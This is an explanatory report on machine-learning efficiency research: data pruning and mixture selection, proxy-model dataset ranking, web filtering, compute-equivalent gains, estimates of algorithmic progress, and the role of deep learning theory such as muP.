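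In practice nobody has the teacher's weights, so developers must rank examples with an imperfect model. If that model's weights are at an angle of 10 degrees to the teacher's, pruning a very large dataset below 24% of its original size brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, most ranking methods did poorly, and the best ones let the team discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores generally fails once developers keep 30% of the data or less, and so can't beat power-law scaling.

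Later theory has further narrowed the conditions under which discarding data helps. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) found that keeping only hard examples worked best when data were abundant and the labels were good. If either condition failed, using all the data was better. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) considers a linear model with N inputs and P examples, where P is much larger than N. The best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples, which makes error fall as N/P instead of √(N/P). With 1,000 inputs and 100,000 examples, the developer would keep 2,000 examples, and error would be on the order of 0.01 instead of 0.1. But P includes the discarded examples, so error still follows a power law in the size of the original dataset.

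Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain why fine-tuning on a small, selected dataset sometimes works better than using a larger one and sometimes works worse. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, after training on 1,000 selected examples, but 53.3% after training on the pool of 59,000 they came from. In a separate study, accuracy on the hardest AIME questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the model could already solve most of the problems and needed only refinement, but still had to learn how to solve the hardest ones. The two studies used different data, so their results fit the theory but don't really test it.

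### Pruning web data

Sorscher and colleagues also proposed a cheap way to rank examples without labels. A pretrained model turns each example into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an algorithm groups examples with similar embeddings. Developers then discard the examples closest to the center of each group, which are the most typical.

Duplicates interfere with grouping web documents. *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) found dense groups of pages all generated from one template, such as advertisements for Nike shoes. Its method removes near-copies, groups the remaining documents again, and prunes the most typical ones.

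"D4: Improving LLM Pretraining via Document De-Duplication and Diversification" tested its data selection method by training a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. With D4, the model needed 20% fewer steps to match the perplexity of a baseline trained on randomly selected text that had already been through ordinary deduplication. This saved about 4,300 GPU-hours, but computing the embeddings D4 uses to select text took 888. The net saving was about 16% of the run, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.19. In a smaller model, two passes over 20 billion selected tokens also worked better than one pass over 40 billion random ones.

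The savings were larger for models that match images to captions. Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, removed near-copies from 440 million image–caption pairs, then pruned the remaining 277 million. One model trained with 27.7% of the usual data and compute, about a 3.6-fold reduction, scored 1.1 percentage points higher on ImageNet. Competitive results in finding images from captions, however, took about 55% of the usual compute.

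Ari Morcos, a senior author of the pruning theory, co-wrote both studies, so the theory clearly influenced work on large datasets. Neither study demonstrated exponential scaling, but both found useful savings at particular sizes. Some of the benefit came from removing duplicates, which developers had good reason to do anyway.

### Small models that choose data for large ones

Developers also have to decide how much text to take from each source, such as Wikipedia, books and code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used small models to choose this mixture. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on an ordinary mixture. They then trained a proxy model of the same size and compared the two models' losses on each source:

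excess loss = proxy's loss − reference's loss

A high excess loss means that the proxy still has something to learn from that source, because a model of the same size has already done better on it. Text that is inherently unpredictable has a high loss in both models, so its excess loss is low. After each step, DoReMi updates each source's share of the mixture:

new share ∝ old share × e^(excess loss)

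If two sources have equal shares and excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, their new shares are about 60% and 40%. The final mixture uses each source's average share over the whole proxy run.

The team applied this to the Pile, a public dataset with 22 sources, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new mixture. General web text rose from 11% to 61% of the data, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The model reached the baseline's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small runs took 8% as much compute as the full large run, so the overall gain in compute efficiency was about 2.2-fold. Loss fell even on sources whose shares had shrunk.

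The baseline may have been easy to beat, because the Pile's creators had chosen its mixture by judgment. On another dataset, with eight sources, DoReMi had a smaller effect and only matched a mixture that developers had tuned on benchmark tasks. DoReMi also produced a different mixture for the Pile when the proxy model had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million.

### Do small runs rank datasets reliably?

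In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which dataset will be best for a larger one. They compared 23 datasets using small models with 70 million to 125 million parameters and larger ones with up to 1 billion. Unlike most earlier studies, they tuned the larger model's settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would before a large run. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

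At the usual learning rates, the correlation between the small proxy models' rankings of datasets and the target model's was below 0.75. A slight change in learning rate could reverse a ranking. For example, a small model did better when trained on DCLM-Baseline, a widely used web dataset, than on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, but the order flipped at a slightly higher learning rate.

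Wang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for how one training step changes the loss on validation text:

change ≈ −η × (g_val · g_train) + (η²/2) × curvature term

Here η is the learning rate, and g_val and g_train are the gradients on the validation and training text. The first term measures how well the two gradients align. The second depends on how sharply the validation loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 3 and a curvature term of 200, while B has 2 and 20. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss more, by 0.0029 against 0.0020 for B. At 0.02, B lowers it more, by 0.036 against 0.020 for A.

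Their solution is to train proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001. The first term then dominates, and the correlation between the proxy's ranking of the datasets and the target's rose above 0.92 for all three proxies tested. The proxies learn poorly at these rates, but they are used only to rank the datasets.

The result is encouraging for developers, but 1 billion parameters is tiny by frontier standards. The method also tends to select training text that resembles the validation text, so a poor choice of validation text could lead to a poor dataset. Research on filtering suggests that the best dataset changes with the amount of compute, in which case no single ranking can be right at every scale.

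### How much filtering saves

DCLM-Baseline comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing ways of filtering web text. The dataset's main filter is a simple classifier that favors pages resembling clear explanations on Reddit and answers to instructions. The developers chose those examples by testing candidates against benchmarks.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) explicitly targets benchmarks by ranking web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. The study trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations each. On ten benchmarks, the new filter had a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered data, which implies a gain of about 2.2 for DCLM-Baseline over unfiltered data. The unfiltered data had already been through basic cleaning, so the gain over raw web pages could be larger.

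Part of the gain comes from choosing text that suits the tests. The researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions and removed text that overlapped with the test questions, but models trained on text chosen for these benchmarks were weaker at other tasks. When the researchers aimed the filter at 39 other benchmarks, models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. Good filtering therefore seems to improve models more generally, though by less than the main reported gain.

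The best filter also gets looser as compute grows. Keeping the top 3% of text worked best at 10²⁰ operations, and the study's trend, extrapolated beyond its largest runs, points to 30% at 10²³. This is partly because a strict filter leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that high-quality data quickly lose value with repetition, so a developer with more compute should eventually add lower-quality data.

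*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped the smallest model, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss. Even adding documents whose words had been shuffled helped a large enough model after many passes through the data.

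The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so long runs repeated them hundreds of times. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a future shortage of text than about current training. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in DataComp-LM's collection would beat training on a filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 160,000 times the compute of the larger Apertus run. Below that budget, filtering should still save compute, but the savings should shrink as budgets grow.

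### Tracing behavior to training examples

Data attribution tries to identify which training examples caused a model's behavior. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. If developers give one example a little extra weight ε in training, the effect on some quantity f, such as the log-probability of an answer, is approximately

change in f ≈ −ε × (∇f · H⁻¹∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that example, and H is the curvature matrix of the total training loss. Multiplying ∇L by H⁻¹ estimates how far the weights would move before the gradient from the rest of the data balanced the gradient from that example, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in f.

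Anthropic researchers used influence functions in 2023 to study how language models generalize. Safety researchers want to know, for example, whether a disturbing answer imitates a few documents or reflects something the model has learned more broadly. But if f is the loss on text that a developer cares about, the same formula identifies the examples that would lower that loss most. Replacing H⁻¹ with a learning rate gives the alignment term in Wang and colleagues' approximation, and they describe this term as widely used for selecting data.

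In one documented case of attribution used for efficiency, Sorscher and colleagues chose which ImageNet images to discard using a score developed by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang. The score estimates how much a network relies on memorizing an image, based on how much more likely the network is to label that image correctly if it was trained on it. This was the best existing method they tested, but computing the score took an enormous amount of compute. Their own grouping method, which needed little compute, did as well until they had discarded 20–30% of the images.

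Language model developers also have alternatives to attribution for selecting training data. In DataComp-LM's tests, a simple text classifier beat several more elaborate methods. So attribution research probably gives developers only a modest advantage over the tools they already have, while safety researchers have fewer alternatives for explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

Data selection can also deliberately weaken a model in a chosen domain, which is useful if the domain is dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes selected tokens so that models improve more slowly in that domain as compute grows. It measures the effect by how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the filtered model's loss there. If a filtered model trained with 10²¹ operations only matches an ordinary one trained with 10¹⁹, filtering has made 99% of its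 compute ineffective in that domain.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, examines this claim using nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 of the reduction, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient software for 2.5 and better data for 8. Nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, while GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit.

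Under these guesses, data is the largest single contributor, but it accounts for a little under half of the non-hardware improvement on a logarithmic scale. The controlled comparisons make a factor of 8 plausible for a small model tested on knowledge and reasoning. They don't show that data matters as much at the frontier, where the best filters probably discard less data.

The answer also depends on how one measures progress, because a model can do better on benchmarks without a lower loss. Loss is an average over all the validation text, much of which may have little to do with the benchmarks. Suppose 90% of the validation text is ordinary web pages and 10% is educational. If filtering the training data raises the loss on web pages from 3.00 to 3.03 and lowers it on educational text from 2.50 to 2.30, the average rises from 2.950 to 2.957, although the model has become much better at predicting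 the material that exams cover.

A data-pruning method from Tirumala and colleagues raised average accuracy on 16 tasks but made loss on web text worse, especially on easy passages similar to those it had pruned. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and co-authors in which a quality filter improved benchmark scores without lowering loss, even on high-quality text. Estimates of progress based on loss can therefore miss much of the benefit of better data, while estimates based on benchmarks can overstate it when developers have chosen the data to suit the tests.

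## How much compute is one training insight worth?

Most training improvements that researchers have measured in isolation would save a developer less than half its compute. At recent rates, even halving compute is worth only about three months of progress. It is usually worth less, because developers already have overlapping methods and someone else would often have found the new one soon.

### Reading a gain off two loss curves

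Because a compute-equivalent gain can change with the size of the run, Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function f(C), where C is the old method's compute and C / f(C) is what the new method needs to reach the same loss. Two fitted loss curves are enough to calculate it. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before 2017, and transformers built in an early style. Their fits are

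LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

With 10¹⁷ operations, the LSTM's loss is 4.78. The transformer's curve reaches 4.78 at about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, so f(10¹⁷) is about 13. Solving for any C gives

f(C) ≈ C^0.247 / 1,250

The gain is therefore scale-dependent, growing by a factor of about 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute. If the two curves had the same exponent, C would drop out of the formula and the gain would be the same at every scale.

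When the gain depends on scale, it also matters which model's compute is held fixed. A transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations using about 230 times less compute. But an LSTM would need about 1,400 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, because the gap is wider at the scale the LSTM would need. The 2023 figures in the paper seem to fix the newer model's compute, which gives the larger number. If the old method's loss levels off before it reaches the new method's, no amount of compute is enough and the gain has no finite value.

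### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their version, each parameter and training token becomes more effective every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency over the whole period.

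Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods had produced it. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one part at a time and measured how much compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is weak and typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
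| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The changes produced a smaller gain together than their separate results predicted. Multiplying those results predicts a 21.7-fold gain for the whole move from an LSTM to a modern transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 5.9 and 2.7.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

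Published estimates for changes they didn't test contribute a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, the total at small scale is only about 76, 290 times too small.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023. At that budget, replacing LSTMs with transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7-fold and everything else gives 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360, and on a log scale the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total. Early and modern transformers had almost the same exponent, so later architectural changes seem to help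 about as much in small runs as in large ones.

The total is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter post by Anson Ho, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure comes from extending the fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs may also scale better than these fits suggest, because researchers have put far less effort into tuning them at scale.

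The estimate has already changed between versions. The abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference put the total for 2012–2023 at 6,930, about twice the current figure. For the original version, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, attributed 91% of the gain at a 2025 budget of 2 × 10²³ operations to the two large changes. The claim that these two changes produced most of the gain has been more stable than the total, and it held in all the sensitivity tests.

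The split between the two is less certain. The factor of 3.7 relies on the original Chinchilla constants. The corrected constants give about 2.3, which shifts credit to the transformer without changing the total. Only the Chinchilla gain came from research on training and scaling, since the transformer was a new architecture.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.3 to 60, largely because they count different things.

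Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a weakness in the 8-month figure. The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality, a developer with better methods might also use more data, or it might use less because it is already ahead. Either habit distorts the estimated value of data, and the rate of progress depends on that value:

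rate of progress = yearly improvement in loss / improvement from extra data

Ho and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.04 for data, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. If the whole difference is bias, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the bias could also make the estimate too low. In his simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the method gave 16.5% when better developers used more data and 93% when they used less.

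Ho now thinks that progress is faster than he originally estimated. In the Epoch AI post, he guesses that total training efficiency, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He accepts that much of this may come from better data or from using a few scale-dependent methods at larger scales. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly improvement for models from 2023 to 2025, based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models, which makes them look very efficient but does little to advance the frontier.

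Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that companies regularly discover "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and a few of about 10x. He guessed that together they give about 4x a year. Steven Byrnes disputes this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have contributed less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes and about 2x for methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

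Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication between them lowers the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore it to 60%, they might claim a multiplier of 1.5, although the company has already counted the new chips as extra compute. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, and that Gundlach and colleagues had tested just six of more than 40 innovations. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and Amodei can see results that outsiders can't. But Amodei's figure is an informal guess with no published data to support it.

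Direct experiments on small models show slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and looked for the smallest compute budget at which each combination matched a reference score. Over the six years, better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12.0. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total, which is less than the 44 expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

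*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), also by Gundlach, analyzes the public contest where Muon first became known. With the data and model size held fixed, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year. Some winning tricks, including certain learning-rate adjustments, work only at the contest's scale.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer and Chinchilla | about 1.3 |
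| Patel and Han | Recipes and data in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Contest on GPT-2-sized models, fixed data | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Amodei | Multipliers found by frontier companies | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including after pretraining | about 10 |
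| MIRI | Catching up with existing abilities | 16–60 |

Many of these numbers could be right at once. Efficiency at a fixed small budget might improve by 60% a year while frontier developers see a much larger gain, because they also spend more compute, collect private data and train models to reason. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models trained on growing budgets gain 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but make no yearly progress compared with ordinary transformers, because their gain over transformers stays constant at a factor of 2.

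### Converting a gain into time

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If it grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of f after t years, where gᵗ = f. Solving for t gives

time = ln f / ln g years

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 15. A gain of 1.2 is then worth 0.182 / 2.708 = 0.067 years, or about 25 days. A gain of 2 is worth about 93 days.

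The right value of g is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute used for notable models. Multiplying this by the efficiency gains in the table above gives a g of about 6 with Patel and Han's figure, 12 with Ho and colleagues' figure, and 41 with Ho's later guess.

| Gain | g = 6 | g = 15 | g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19 days | 13 days | 9 days |
| 1.2 | 37 days | 25 days | 18 days |
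| 2 | 141 days | 93 days | 69 days |
| 4 | 282 days | 187 days | 137 days |

The faster the field is moving, the less time a given insight is worth. If physical compute stopped growing and efficiency still tripled every year, a twofold gain would be worth about 230 days. The gain and g should also cover the same kind of training. If g includes rapid progress in training models to reason, it understates how many days a pretraining gain is worth.

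We can also use the formula to check whether a claimed rate of progress is plausible. Tripling efficiency in a year takes about six independent gains of 1.2x each. Any one insight of that size is a small part of the trend if such insights are common. Unless they are, efficiency can't grow that fast without a few large gains or help from scale.

### From a published gain to real acceleration

The estimate of 25 days for a gain of 1.2 applies if the leading developer adopts the method, has nothing like it already and gets the full benefit at its own scale.

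Scale is the easiest of these to correct for, at least in principle, because we can use the value of f at the size of a frontier run. Moonshot AI's curves for Muon imply a gain of 2.3 at the smallest compute budget it tested and about 1.4 for a run the size of Apertus. With g at 15, those gains correspond to 112 days and 45 days.

Overlap with known methods reduces the gain further. In the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined changes from LSTM to modern transformer kept about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a log scale. The four later changes to the transformer kept less than a quarter by one measure and just over three-quarters by the other. If a new method with a gain of 1.2 keeps two-thirds, it is worth 17 days instead of 25. If it also helps only with pretraining, and pretraining takes half the developer's training compute, it is worth about 8 days. If there is a 50% chance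 that the leading developer adopts it, the expected value is 4 days. Pretraining's share of compute and the chance of adoption are both assumptions.

The largest adjustment is for how soon others would have found the method. Suppose they would have found it T years later. The acceleration is then at most the smaller of

T and ln f / ln g

With a gain of 2 and T at two months, no capability arrives more than two months early as a direct result. Early publication doesn't directly bring forward a capability that is still five years away, because developers would have had the method for almost all of that time anyway. It could do so indirectly, for instance if better models bring in more investment or speed up other research during those two months.

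Scale-dependent methods, whose gains are largest at the frontier, may also be the ones that others would find soonest once they had enough compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a bad implementation would then beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. The same method might look unimpressive in a small experiment, where its advantage is smaller than the effect of careful tuning. This argument is weaker for a wholly new architecture, since someone has to think of it before anyone can test it.

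Mixture-of-experts models may be another example. Gundlach and colleagues give them a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10²² operations and another that found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. The two studies' estimates differ, but both found that the gain grows with compute.

### What is muP worth?

For muP, the calculation needs two parts, because better settings can improve the final run while cheaper tuning saves compute before it starts.

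The most favorable estimate for the final run is the GPT-3 experiment's gain of about 1.8 after accounting for the compute used for tuning, which would be worth 79 days with g at 15. This assumes the developer would otherwise have used clearly worse settings. Compared with well-chosen modern settings, the measured gain was about 1, which is worth about zero days. CompleteP's gain of 1.13 over ordinary muP would be worth 17 days if it held at frontier scale.

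The value of cheaper tuning depends on how much compute developers spend on it:

f = 1 / (1 − share of compute spent on tuning × fraction of tuning compute saved)

A related method gives a rough guide to the second number. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) fits formulas to models with 100 million and 500 million parameters to choose settings for further training of larger ones. This took 92% less compute than searching at full size for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 73% less for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion.

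If a developer used 10% of its compute for tuning and muP saved 92% of that, f would be 1.10, worth 13 days. If tuning took 2%, f would be 1.02, worth two or three days. Both figures are high, since no frontier developer would search a full grid of settings at full size. A shorter search might matter more for the schedule than for the compute budget, because the final run can't start until the developer has chosen its settings.

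Frontier developers can also use fitted learning-rate formulas instead of muP, and these did slightly better in the one direct comparison. For a developer that can use them, muP's direct effect is probably worth days at most. It could be worth weeks or a few months to a team that would otherwise have guessed the learning rate, but such a team is unlikely to be leading the field.

### What the number leaves out

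A compute-equivalent gain counts operations, so it misses methods that make the same operations run faster. FlashAttention, for example, can shorten training considerably by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. In the GPT-2 contest, improvements of this kind contributed only a factor of about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026, when the software was already highly optimized, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. A comparison of the original GPT-2 with a 2024 copy suggests a factor of about 2.25 over the previous five years, although the inputs to that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

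Stability is harder to express as a multiplier. A normalization method might save little compute in a small test and still prevent a large run from diverging. Patel and Han argue that the main benefit of better model recipes was to make larger amounts of compute usable, but they couldn't measure this in their small runs. If the old method fails altogether at some scale, no amount of extra compute will let it match the new one, so any finite multiplier understates the new method's value.

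The measure also leaves out the compute and memory needed to run a model after training. Grouped-query attention saves memory during use, but it doesn't lower the training loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute, but these models also need much more compute to answer each question. A gain based on pretraining loss would miss both the improvement and the extra compute per question.

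Finally, the number leaves out any research that a method makes possible, such as the fairer comparisons between architectures that muP allows.

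## Has deep learning theory sped up frontier AI?

Experiments on how networks train have almost certainly sped up frontier AI, mainly by producing scaling laws. There is less evidence that mathematical theory has. The best candidates are muP and Muon, but it is hard to tell how much the mathematics mattered to either.

### Fitted laws and derived results

"Deep learning theory" can mean deriving results from first principles or fitting formulas to experiments. Work on data mixtures includes both. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, describe a theorem on training one model on several sources of data instead of a separate model on each. If the sources are similar enough and the model is large enough, the joint model has a tighter guaranteed limit on its error. A developer can't use this to decide how much of each source to include.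 The survey also covers "data mixing laws", which researchers fit to small training runs:

loss on one source = c + k × e^(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …)

Each r is one source's share of the training data, and c, k and the t's are fitted constants. Suppose the fitted formula for loss on code is 1.0 + 1.5 × e^(−2r), where r is the share of code. Raising that share from 10% to 30% lowers the predicted loss from 2.23 to 1.82. A developer can use this prediction to choose a data mix, although nobody derived the formula from how networks learn.

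Scaling laws are also fitted to data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, calls them an empirical discovery. If fitted laws count as theory, then theory has clearly sped up frontier AI. It is harder to tell whether derived results have done so.

For decades, most derived results were about generalization to unseen data. Theorists tried to bound the gap between training and test error using the complexity of the functions a model could learn. The forum essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) explains why this failed. By the standard measures of complexity, even a network with 100,000 parameters should have been useless on new data, yet by the mid-2010s networks with tens of millions were the best image classifiers. Theorists hoped that a better measure would show that these networks were simple.

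In 2016, a team trained standard image networks on labels assigned at random. One network learned 95.2% of the random labels in its ImageNet training set. The same kind of network, trained the same way on correct labels, does well on new images. So a measure that depends only on the network and the training method can't explain why these networks generalize. By then, developers had been building successful networks for years without help from generalization theory.

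### Three tests

A theoretical result has materially sped up frontier AI if it passes three tests:

- Frontier developers used it.
- It came from theory earlier than trial and error would have found it.
- The gain was large.

The rules for changing the batch size show why timing is difficult to judge. Theorists have explained why the learning rate can double along with the batch size in plain stochastic gradient descent by treating training as a steady drift plus random noise. With D training examples, a batch size of B and a learning rate of η, there are D/B steps. The noise in each gradient has a variance proportional to 1/B, so

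total drift ∝ (D / B) × η = D × (η / B)

total noise variance ∝ (D / B) × η² / B = D × (η / B)²

Both depend only on η/B, so doubling the batch size and the learning rate together leaves them unchanged.

Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its typical size. If that size is mostly noise, it shrinks as 1/√B, and the same calculation gives

total drift ∝ (D / B) × η × √B = D × (η / √B)

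total noise variance ∝ (D / B) × η² = D × (η / √B)²

Sadhika Malladi and co-authors argued in 2022 that a team training with Adam should multiply the learning rate by √2, or about 1.41, when it doubles the batch size. Their rule corrects the mistake of applying the older rule to Adam. But a team could also find the new rule by tuning a small model at a few batch sizes, so the theory may have saved no more than a few weeks of experiments.

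### The argument that theory has helped

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues listed four areas where theory already supports practice: scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, optimizers with a theoretical motivation, and data attribution. They call such results "local theories", because a developer can use one without a theory of the whole model. Imbue, an AI company where Simon works, claimed when announcing the paper that muP is "now used in production-scale LLM training", but named no developer.

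Hyperparameter transfer is probably their best example, because muP came out of a long effort to describe infinitely wide networks. Suppose a network with one hidden layer adds up the outputs of N units and divides the sum by √N. If training moves every unit by a small amount δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by

N × δ / √N = √N × δ

Each of the network's N units has to move by only 1/√N to change the output by 1. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01. The units change less as the network gets wider, which leads to lazy learning. In the limit of infinite width, theorists derived exact equations for training, but real networks learn new features and often do better than the equations predict.

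Dividing by N instead of √N gives

N × δ / N = δ

Now each unit has to move by 1 however wide the network is, so it does learn new features. Several groups worked out this second limit around 2018, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Researchers at Google were meanwhile studying how signals pass through deep networks with random weights. Greg Yang, who had worked with some of them, developed a framework that covers deep networks during training. It writes settings such as the learning rate as

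learning rate = base rate × width^c

and asks which exponents c still give useful training as width grows without limit. As Simon and colleagues explain, every choice that neither blows up nor leaves the network unchanged leads to one of two outcomes. Either the features freeze or they keep changing, and muP is the choice that keeps them changing.

Simon and colleagues also concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that developers found most of their methods by trial and error. Their list of open problems includes explaining the exponents of scaling laws and the success of Adam and Muon. The theory behind muP describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but the width of real models is far smaller than the size of their datasets. Researchers have only begun to explain why the best settings stabilize at such modest widths.

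Their optimism is mostly about the future. Many theorists believe that a real network is a noisy approximation of an infinitely large one, an idea the paper calls the Discretization Hypothesis. If it is right, theories of infinite networks should become more accurate as models grow. For example, the random error in an average over n independent units shrinks as 1/√n, from about 6% at a width of 256 to 0.8% at 16,384. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that developers couldn't get any other way.

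Gan and colleagues argue for patience by pointing out that 40 years passed between Einstein's equation for mass and energy and the atomic bomb, and 33 between the universal approximation theorem and ChatGPT. That theorem is a poor example of theory leading to practice, because it guarantees that some network can approximate any continuous function but doesn't show that training will find that network. Polynomials have a similar guarantee, but they aren't used to build language models.

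### The argument that it hasn't

*Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong post responding to the paper, accepts that some theory of deep learning will probably emerge but doubts that it will be useful or broad. The reviewer thinks the field has so far mainly produced more theory, explaining patterns that people already knew. The reviewer makes an exception for muP, but adds that developers could have found such rules through experiments or with toy models. The reviewer also talked to deep learning engineers and concluded that academic theories of this kind "have not been useful in practice for LLMs".

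The argument about toy models shows only that people could have reached muP with much less mathematics. Yang himself used a simple linear network to show how the scaling rules arise, but a derivation from a toy model is still theory. The argument about experiments is stronger, because developers can already use fitted learning-rate formulas instead of muP.

The engineers' testimony is hard to weigh, partly because the review doesn't identify them, their number or their employers. Engineers can also use a theoretical result without knowing it, for example by choosing Muon in PyTorch or copying a configuration file that contains muP's multipliers. Their experience is good evidence that engineers rarely consult theory in their daily work, which Simon and colleagues accept, but weaker evidence about where their tools came from.

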